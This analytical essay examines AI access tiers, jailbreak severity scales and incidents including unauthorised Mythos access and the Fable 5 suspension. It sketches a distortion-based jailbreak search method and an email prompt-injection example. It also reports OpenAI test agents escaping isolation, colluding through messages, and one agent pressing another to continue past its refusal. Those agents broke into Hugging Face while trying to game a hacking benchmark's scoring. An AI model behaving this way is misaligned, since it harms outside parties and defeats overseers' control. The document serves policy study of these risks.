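Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 and returned to the public in July. Anthropic then published a four-category list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers are meant to do on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
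| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already can | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, repairing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs | Allow |

"Dual use" means that attackers and defenders need the same thing. Anthropic wrote that, for high-risk dual use, legitimate work differs from harmful work only in who is doing it and "under what authorization". It judged that prohibited uses would help attackers so much more than defenders that it should block them for everyone using Fable 5. For the harmless uses on its list, Anthropic has little need to know who is asking.

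A user's tier should therefore matter mainly for findings in the high-risk category. If a jailbreak gets Fable to write an exploit, it matters whether the user could have applied for that service. No approval would have made a request for ransomware acceptable, so a rule that lowered the severity of every flaw in a restricted tier would treat two different cases alike.

However, what counts as high-risk can change. Anthropic acknowledged that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it had prohibited, such as evading detection and copying data out of a network. Its list of activities banned in every tier since October does not explicitly include evading detection or developing malware, and Red Team Access covers developing offensive tools. This suggests that some requests moved from "prohibited" to "allowed with authorisation" once the company could check who was asking, though the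 list gives only examples, so it does not prove that Anthropic now permits the activities it omits.

The line between high-risk and low-risk use can also move when the model and its users stay the same. Anthropic puts a vulnerability in the high-risk category if other widely available models can't easily find it. When a competitor releases a model that can easily find it, helping with the same search becomes low-risk, and a jailbreak that enabled that help matters less in every tier.

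### How a tier differs from a network boundary

A tier also resembles a network boundary in how Anthropic advises its customers to manage it. Anthropic tells them to treat a place in its programme "like any other privileged access" and to give the highest tier only to people whose work the lower tiers still block. This is the same principle that network administrators use when they give each person the least access they need.

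Unlike a login, which leaves the program behind it unchanged, a trusted tier gives fewer people a model that refuses less. In OpenAI's August test, the Red model completed 95.0% of the advanced requests, about 63 times the 1.5% that GPT-5.6 Sol completed with standard safeguards. If malicious users had the same success rates in practice, the Red tier would have to receive less than one sixty-third as many malicious requests as the public service to produce fewer harmful answers. Good vetting might well achieve that. The comparison probably overstates the danger of the tier, since some attackers would use a jailbreak to get more than 1.5% of their requests past the public safeguards. But it counts answers rather than damage, and one dishonest tester inside a company that runs a power grid could do a great deal of damage with a few answers.

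A company that puts its backup tool on an internal network does not normally leave another copy on the internet behind a filter. Anthropic, however, uses the same underlying model for Mythos and Fable. It protects Mythos by verifying users and Fable by running classifiers. An outsider who could not pass the verification might try to get around it by jailbreaking Fable. A jailbreak that defeated all the cybersecurity safeguards would give them roughly what Mythos users have.

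OpenAI's specialised models are less open to this because they have their own weights. A person who jailbreaks GPT-5.6 Sol gets only that model's capabilities. But in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was sometimes just as capable as the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities and, under the standard length limit, on a harder exploit-writing test.

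The two kinds of barrier also protect different people. An attacker who misuses a company's backup tool mainly damages that company, which chose who could use the tool and has good reason to choose carefully. A person who misuses a cybersecurity model can attack anybody. The developer decides who gets access, but the victim may be a hospital that has never dealt with the developer and has no say in its vetting. OpenAI accepts that wider access requires more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission. The owner of an internal tool already knows most of this from a user's login, because the tool acts only on the owner's systems.

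A developer can make a tier more like a network boundary by offering results instead of access. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Since August, business customers outside the vetted programme have been able to have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a description of each vulnerability, a rating and a suggested repair, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This lets many more people benefit from the restricted model without the relaxed safeguards that vetted users get.

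A report of an unknown vulnerability could still help an attacker if other companies use the same code. Anthropic's argument that the risk is much lower therefore depends partly on whether customers scan only their own code, as Anthropic intends. But a jailbreak that works in conversation would be of little use to a customer who cannot converse with the model. In that case, the type of access limits the harm directly, unlike a list of approved users.

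### How well tiers hold

An access tier limits exposure only if it keeps everyone else out. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, but withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it considered strong enough for a general release, so it relied on limiting access to a dozen named partners and about 40 other organisations. A small group outside the tier apparently got in on its first day.

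Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that members of a private online chat group had been using the model since the day of the announcement. According to The Next Web's account of that report, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group reached the model through the environment of an outside company that worked for Anthropic, apparently after guessing the model's web address. A contractor's employee seems to have helped. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and said its motive was curiosity.

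Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the group that gained access had not used the model for cyberattacks but could still use it.

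The incident resembles an ordinary network security failure in which an intruder enters through a supplier. But because Anthropic was relying on restricted access, anyone who got past that restriction faced fewer further obstacles than a Fable user does now. The model was also far more exposed than the list of approved partners suggested. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across those companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen".

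Arithmetic supports Lindner's point. If each person with access had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a year, a group of 25 would have about a 2.5% chance of letting at least one in, and a group of 1,000 would have about a 63% chance. Nobody knows the real probability, and it surely differs between companies, but the calculation shows why Anthropic's later limits of 25 and 75 users matter. The lack of a default user limit is therefore a weakness of Defense Access. On one of Anthropic's business plans, approval applies to every user in the organisation.

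The incident shows that a severity rating for a flaw in a restricted tier should not assume that only approved people can use that tier. It does not show how often unapproved people get access to such tiers. Lindner inferred that China must already have breached the model, but the reported facts do not establish that, because a group with help from a contractor's employee may have had an easier route than a foreign intelligence service.

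Stricter checks on customers might not have stopped this group, which came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. An auditor assessing a restricted model's exposure would have to count the developer's contractors, the cloud companies that host the model and each customer's administrators, as well as the people the developer has vetted.

### What defenders gain

Developers accept these risks because blocking everyone would also block the people who repair software. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models had frequently been refusing requests from many defenders when OpenAI introduced the Red model in August. A refusal barely hinders an attacker if another tool will do the job, but it can stop a defender from finding out whether a weakness is real.

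The reported gains are large. According to TechSpot, early Mythos users at about 150 organisations reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. In April Mozilla said it had used the preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two linked vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and reported them to Google.

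These figures do not show how many of the flaws defenders would have found using the public models. Pogorelec, citing Anthropic's announcement, reports a partial comparison from one security firm. Every other frontier model the firm tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found for it. If that ratio held more widely, the restricted model's advantage would be real but smaller than the raw totals suggest. Defenders would also benefit if the model found the other bugs sooner or more cheaply, which the comparison does not measure.

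A trusted tier also gives the developer more control over each user. Someone whom Anthropic bans from the public model might try again under a new name, but a penetration tester in the verified programme has submitted identity documents or an employer's registration details, and could lose a tool they need for work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in the Red Team or Specialized tier, all its workspaces on Anthropic's developer platform lose access until it complies.

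That control depends on the developer noticing the misuse. The chat group reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks without attacking anyone, so a monitor that looks for cyberattacks would have had little to detect. Some approved organisations are exempt from Anthropic's data-retention rule, so the company keeps no record of their conversations. Anthropic is developing a system in which eligible customers store the data themselves. Close monitoring can justify allowing more time to repair a flaw in a restricted tier, but only for accounts whose activity the developer can see.

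## How published scales rate flaws in AI systems

Developers cannot prevent every jailbreak, so they have to decide which ones to deal with first. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST. Software companies accepted long ago that their products will always have flaws, and they use CVSS scores to compare how severe those flaws are. Anthropic published a first draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks after Fable 5 returned to the public in July.

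### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it would not apply to one that unlocked advice on biological weapons. An analyst scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find its level.

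| Axis | What the analyst considers | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or kinds of attack |
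| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or one or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain and breadth describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker (severity), while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon it could become a real problem (urgency). Anthropic therefore adds severity and urgency, much as CVSS does. A powerful jailbreak that almost nobody knows about could get the same level as a weaker one that anyone can find online.

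Capability gain concerns skill in attacking computers, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in prompting models. Suppose a jailbreak takes a practised prompter two days of trial and error but produces an exploit only a top security expert could have written. The jailbreak would score high for capability gain and low for ease. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise. For example, if a model reports a hundred suspected vulnerabilities and only five are real, the attacker may need an expert to pick out the real ones.

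If the capability gain is zero, the analyst stops there and records CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise if they think it understates the risk but may not lower. They might raise it because the model has revealed a new and critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it because nobody can close the gap soon, or because the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with other unrepaired findings, as with chains of flaws in ordinary software.

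The ban on lowering a level partly guards against developers playing down flaws in their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers like to boast of how well their models withstood outside testers, which gives them a reason to understate what the testers find. But a developer that grades its own model also chooses the four scores, so it could still reach CJS-0 by deciding that the capability gain is zero.

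Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it says it will start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Active use by attackers isn't one of the four axes, though, so reviewers would presumably have to account for it by raising the level. CISA's rules for software include a separate question about active use.

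### The same answer at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used Java logging library. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a server by getting the server to log a specially written line of text. Anthropic first imagines a jailbroken model finding the vulnerability that month, assuming no other tool or model could. This jailbreak is severe because it gives the attacker a way into many systems that they would otherwise lack. Anthropic then imagines someone jailbreaking a present-day model to find the same vulnerability. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the severity level drops to CJS-0.

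Log4Shell can still do great damage on an unpatched server. The rating drops because Anthropic is rating the jailbreak, and today's attacker could have found the vulnerability without it, using an ordinary scanner. FIRST applies the same principle to software when it tells analysts to count only what an attacker gains from a flaw.

The model behaves the same way at both dates, and only the tools that other people have are different. So Anthropic already lets something outside the model affect severity. Someone could argue that it should also lower the score when the public can't reach the jailbroken model.

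The draft has no axis for who can reach the model. Discoverability comes closest, but it concerns who can get the technique, and someone who has the technique may still lack access to the model. If somebody posted a jailbreak online that worked only on a version of Mythos that 25 people at one company can use, it would get the top score for discoverability, although almost nobody who read the post could try it. Ease of weaponisation would not account for access either, because it covers the effort and skill of a user who is already prompting the model.

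Reviewers could not correct for the small number of users afterwards, because they may not lower a level. They could raise the level if, for instance, those 25 people tested the control systems of power stations and the scores did not reflect the danger. Under the draft, affecting a restricted tier can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity but never lower it.

Leaving out an access axis makes sense for Fable 5, the model that prompted the draft. Anyone could sign up for the model, so every jailbreak of it would have scored the same on that axis.

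Access affects the result indirectly, because Anthropic compares the jailbroken model with publicly available tools, which exclude restricted models such as Mythos 5. A jailbreak that gave the public Mythos-level skills would therefore have a high capability gain for as long as those skills were otherwise restricted. Anthropic does not consider who can use the jailbroken model itself.

This comparison can leave a shared flaw unfixed if every developer relies on it. If five public models have the same gap in their safeguards, each developer can truthfully report that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because the other four would give an attacker the same help. All five record CJS-0 and none has a reason to close the gap, even though attackers would lose that help if all five did. Measuring what one jailbreak adds is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model. A regulator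 responsible for the whole industry would also need to know what attackers would lose if every developer closed the gap.

Discoverability scores can go out of date as quickly as those for capability gains. An attacker who can only send prompts to a model normally can't tell from a refusal how close the prompt came to working. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how the UK AI Security Institute overcame this in February 2026. The attacker takes a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses and adds random distortions to the text until some versions get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a measure of progress, adjusting the wording of the attack to raise it while gradually removing the distortions, until prompts in normal text work.

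CNAS reports that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. A technique that deserved a zero because it took specialists months might now take a skilled team an afternoon. Less skilled attackers may not need the new method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

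### Later proposals

Anthropic called its scale an early draft and invited criticism. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, and none of them concerns who can use the jailbroken model.

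CNAS had suggested four axes of its own on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. One, "universality", resembles Anthropic's breadth but applies across subjects, so a jailbreak that works for both hacking and biological weapons scores higher than one that works only for hacking. Another, "unlocks", measures how dangerous the released material is, given what people can already get elsewhere. A third, "diffusion", measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

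The fourth axis, "depth", has no counterpart in Anthropic's scale. A jailbreak has little depth if it works only for a single exchange, more if it works throughout a conversation, and the most if it still works while the model carries out a long task as an agent. Depth matters because a model that stays jailbroken through a long task could carry out many steps of an attack itself, whereas a single reply can only help a person carry them out.

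CNAS discusses access as part of the government's response to a severe jailbreak. The options include having the flaw fixed, limiting the model to users with verified identities, and ending public access. Restricting access can therefore be a response to a high rating. If it also lowered the rating, the reason for the restriction would disappear, and the developer could reopen the model to everyone with the jailbreak still working. A developer can avoid this by keeping the rating the same when access changes and recording the remaining risk separately.

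A common scale would do little good at companies that do not accept reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google said it did so because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

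### Microsoft's table and OWASP's score

Microsoft's published severity table for AI systems covers several kinds of flaw that Anthropic's scale does not. One is prompt injection, in which instructions from an untrusted source change what a model does. Suppose an assistant reads a worker's email, and a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the worker is the victim even though they did nothing unusual, whereas in the jailbreaks that Anthropic rates, the person using the model is the attacker.

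The table below gives some of Microsoft's ratings, from low through moderate and important to critical.

| Flaw | Circumstances | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that lets an attacker take another user's data or act with their privileges | The victim does not have to do anything | Critical |
| | The victim has to do something, such as click | Important |
| Copying a model's weights or design by questioning the model | They are confidential | Critical |
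| | They are for general business use | Important |
| | They are public | Low |
| Reconstructing records from a model's training data | The data are confidential | Important |
| | The data are for general business use | Moderate |
| | The data are public | Low |

Microsoft rates the effect of an injection, which depends on what the product lets the model do, so the same hidden sentence can get different ratings in different products. The injection is rated critical if the email assistant can forward invoices without anyone's approval, and important if the worker must first click a button. In a product that can only summarise messages, the injection might distort a summary but could not send the invoices anywhere. Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit, but the criteria in its table don't include the number of people who use the product.

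Microsoft rates model theft as more severe when the model is kept secret. In its example, an attacker builds a working equivalent of a model using only the model's answers. The rating is critical if the owner has kept the weights confidential, but low if they are already public, because the thief then gains little that other people could not already get. Restricting a model can therefore make one kind of flaw in it more severe.

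Exposure has the opposite effect when a model produces harmful content. Microsoft does not rate the severity of these findings and decides only whether they are in scope for an investigation. It focuses mainly on finished services that the public can reach or are part of its products, and less on experimental or internal systems. It also considers how detailed the answer is and whether the information is available elsewhere. Its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers only information that is not readily available to the public, a baseline much like Anthropic's.

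A report that an internal prototype gives detailed instructions for a weapon might therefore be out of scope. Excluding such reports is reasonable in a programme for outside researchers, who seldom see prototypes and could otherwise send the company too many reports about unfinished work. But the exclusion would be a poor guide to how dangerous the prototype is, because the instructions would do the same harm if they leaked.

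OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, is developing a broader score, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The project's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies. Resilient Cyber, whose author is also a founding member, reported in mid-2026 that AIVSS had reached version 0.8. The project covers model manipulation, corrupted training data and misaligned agents, and is starting with the security risks of agents. Like CVSS, AIVSS produces a number that depends partly on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw.

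OWASP's project has also adopted elements of SSVC. One of the SSVC questions is about exposure, so an organisation that uses both methods can consider who can reach a flawed system when it sets a deadline, whether or not exposure also changes the score.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The most consequential dispute about a jailbreak's severity came before Anthropic or CNAS published a severity scale. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past the model's safeguards and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". On 12 June, when Anthropic had not immediately fixed the gap and disabled access to the model, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos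 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

According to Resilient Cyber, the government was concerned that a jailbroken frontier model could produce cyberattack tools that would threaten national security in the wrong hands. This concern deserved to be taken seriously because Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's own account could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept the public from using those skills, and researchers had just bypassed some of them.

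CNAS notes that Anthropic had already reported, in its documentation for Fable 5, that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken the model. The institute took hours to make the jailbreak work in single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so the institute's technique was presumably narrower or no longer worked.

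Anthropic first described the Amazon finding as a potential narrow jailbreak for which it had received only "verbal evidence". Over the next two weeks it reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and tested whether other models could do the same things. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit.

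Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was minor. Fable's classifiers block some probably harmless requests as a precaution. This request was one of them, and the answer involved only routine defensive work.

The Amazon finding would probably get CJS-0 on the CJS scale, because models that were already widely available could do everything the researchers had made Fable do. Yet the public lost access for almost three weeks because of the finding. The low rating is not fully independent, since Anthropic drew up the scale in response to this dispute and based the rule that a finding with no capability gain gets CJS-0 on its own main argument.

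The comparison with weaker models is good evidence of what the researchers got from Fable 5, but it tells us less about what else their technique could have produced. An attacker might have used the same prompts to look for a vulnerability that Haiku or GPT-5.5 would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos. It also reports that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the repair. These findings make it less likely that the technique could have led to something much worse, but officials did not have the results of the two-week review when they acted on 12 June.

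The repair was a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Some information may still get through in a very small fraction of cases, though Anthropic says it is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. If Anthropic was right about the severity, the classifier did almost nothing to limit attackers, who could get the same help from other models, and it blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. If the technique could have given attackers more help than the original finding showed, the repair was more useful than that finding suggests.

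An agreed procedure could have settled much of this before anyone lost access. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry. Trying variants would help show whether the technique might go further, as the government worried, and testing other models would check Anthropic's claim that the technique added nothing new. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an independent organisation do the grading. Developers now often use unpublished criteria, which differ so much that a finding rated most severe at one company "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another.

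### Whether a score should include the deployment

Resilient Cyber considers Anthropic's four axes a solid start but argues that they leave out too much about where a model is used. It would also consider which systems the jailbroken model can reach, what data it can see, what it can do without approval and what would happen as a result. In its example, the same jailbreak might make a customer-service chatbot give an embarrassing answer and make an agent that can change a company's live systems shut down a service.

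Defenders of the draft can reply that a shared scale must give each technique a single score. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to discuss a jailbreak's risk in consistent terms. Many companies build products on the same model, and if a jailbreak had a different score in each product, the model's developer could not tell an official how serious it was. Each company can still work out what the shared score means for its own product.

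Which side is right depends partly on whom the attacker wants to harm. Someone who wants an exploit to use against a hospital could get it from a shop's chatbot or a bank's agent, and the harm to the hospital would be the same if both use the same model with the same safeguards. Anthropic's axes suit this kind of misuse. But if the attacker wants to turn an agent against the company that installed it, the harm depends mainly on what the agent can reach, which is closer to how Microsoft rates prompt injection. Resilient Cyber's example is of this second kind, so it is a good reason not to use Anthropic's scale for every attack on an AI system, but a weaker objection to using it to rate misuse.

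The division is less clear for agents. A jailbroken agent that can browse the web and run programs might attack the hospital itself, while a chatbot could only supply instructions. So tools matter for misuse too, and CNAS's depth axis would capture part of the difference. But if the developer also sells direct access to the model, an attacker can often connect it to their own tools. A developer should therefore hesitate to lower a flaw's rating just because one product lacks tools.

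CVSS combines the two approaches by letting each customer adjust the published base score. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak ratings to leave similar adjustments to customers and doubts that most will make them, because most organisations never did so for CVSS. Those customers would then have only the shared score, and a company whose agent runs live systems might rely on a rating that doesn't account for them.

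Access tiers pose less of a problem, because the developer can do the extra work itself. It may know little about the systems customers connect to its model, but it knows which tiers it offers, which safeguards each one has and roughly how many people it has admitted. It could publish one score for a jailbreak and list, for each tier, whether the jailbreak works and what it adds to the help users can already get by asking. For the Amazon technique, the entry for Mythos 5 would have been "adds nothing", because Mythos users already had the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. An official who had seen that entry on 12 June could still have worried about Fable 5, but the jailbreak would have given them no reason to restrict Mythos 5 as well.

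## When the model itself does the harm

A jailbreak does nothing until a person uses it, so a developer can work out what a given jailbreak adds at each access tier. The third premise of the argument is that every flaw in a model works this way, with the harm coming through the people who can reach the model. If so, a developer can limit the harm by admitting few people and choosing them well.

The premise fits a passive program such as the domain-lookup form, which does nothing until someone types into it, but it fits an agent less well. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command, sometimes for days. Someone has to start it, but it can cause harm without anyone attacking it or intending the harm.

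An auditor assessing a web form's exposure mainly asks who can reach it, but for an agent the auditor also has to ask what it can reach. An experimental agent that only three researchers can use may still have access to every public website. An incident in July 2026 showed how much damage such an agent can do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives vulnerable software and has to produce a working exploit, which it proves by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in an environment without direct internet access. It had turned off the classifiers that block hacking in its products to see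 what the models could do without them.

Two models took part. Customers could already use one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a version with full safeguards. The other, a research prototype of similar size, was responsible for most of the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and the company never meant to release it.

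The isolation failed, and more than once. The main dates, from OpenAI's report, are these.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training gain internet access that OpenAI did not intend. An internal team sees some of this activity at about the same time. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking test. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service. OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it. |
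| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent. |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's live systems and gained full control of at least one machine. They took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used strangers' accounts on other services. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach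 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, though its chief executive later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

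The agents were trying to cheat on the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's result.

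Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, and then took part. Others refused. One exchange described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is especially hard to reconcile with the third premise. An agent stopped on the grounds that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation to continue. The instruction came from another copy of a model, so no user had given permission or could have withdrawn it.

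The figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at activity from 7 to 13 July. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that they relied on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own report drew partly on their work, so the two accounts are not independent. But both describe agents that coordinated an attack nobody had ordered, and Hugging Face had detected that attack before it knew who was behind it.

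### Few users, and an internal service

An auditor who ranked OpenAI's models that month by how many people could use them would have put the research prototype last. Two reasons for ranking models this way seemed plausible earlier: a model with few users has fewer chances to cause trouble, and professional users are more likely to notice when something goes wrong.

Neither held here. The prototype had few users, but Wijk and colleagues describe tests, begun on 8 July, that launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. The number of users is a poor measure of how much an agent does, because one employee can start thousands of runs with one command. In this case 700 agents joined the attack, though they were at most 3.5% of the total if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

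Professionals did notice parts of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had been exchanging messages or why it mattered, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. The alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they got back onto the internet. By then Hugging Face had caught the intruder and announced the attack, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

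The same method would have ranked the weak spot too low. The agents got out partly through an internal service that OpenAI ran so that they could install software. Outsiders could not reach the service, but OpenAI had started the agents inside, so they did not need to chain its flaws to a publicly reachable one.

Nobody knew about the flaws in that service, so no repair schedule could have covered them. But companies also use exposure to decide where to look for unknown flaws, and this service would not have seemed urgent to check. On 19 July, agents in another test took over an internal machine with the help of a flaw that was already public. The US federal rules, which do not bind OpenAI, would give an agency at least 60 days to repair such a flaw on an internal system, unless attackers were already known to be using it.

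Lawmakers can make the same mistake about settings. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report certain serious events only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym is a structured test. The exemption makes sense for bad behaviour that stays inside a test, because testers try to provoke it, but the break-in reached Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

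OpenAI's staff launched the agents, so a defender of the third premise could still say, correctly, that the harm came through people. But this no longer supports the case for access tiers, because developers vet users to find out who they are and what they intend. OpenAI already knew who its employees were, and their intentions were good.

### Safeguards that customers had and researchers did not

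In September OpenAI wrote that, based on tests run after the incident, the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented it. According to its technical report, the classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, and a model that reviews risky commands before they run would have caught most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also added the standing instructions and control software from its products. This could cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise systems outside its task to less than 1% of the rate in the research set-up.

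The test required turning off some safeguards, but not all of those that were off. The classifiers would have prevented the incident, but only by blocking the hacking that the test was meant to measure. The reviewing model can stop a command aimed at a stranger's server while letting the assigned exploit through. Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and alert staff can make the same distinction. OpenAI already had such monitors but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the version it has used since the incident would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

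So OpenAI's customers had a better-protected model than its researchers did. Restricted tiers such as Mythos also have fewer users and fewer safeguards, and internal testing has the fewest of both. When a developer removes protections because a setting is closed, that setting may be more dangerous than an open one.

The number of users still affects how often trouble occurs, as does the kind of work they give the model. A hundredfold drop in the rate would not reduce the number of incidents if the public gave the model more than a hundred times as many comparable tasks. OpenAI has enough customers for that, but few of them leave an agent for days on a hacking task that may be impossible, and some of the tests allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's products do.

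OpenAI now says that a model as skilled as GPT-6 Astra could cause severe harm in cyberspace by acting without authorisation, as well as through misuse, and that the risk of unauthorised action exists during internal development and after release. Access tiers address misuse directly, but they affect unauthorised action only through the tasks, tools and safeguards that come with each tier.

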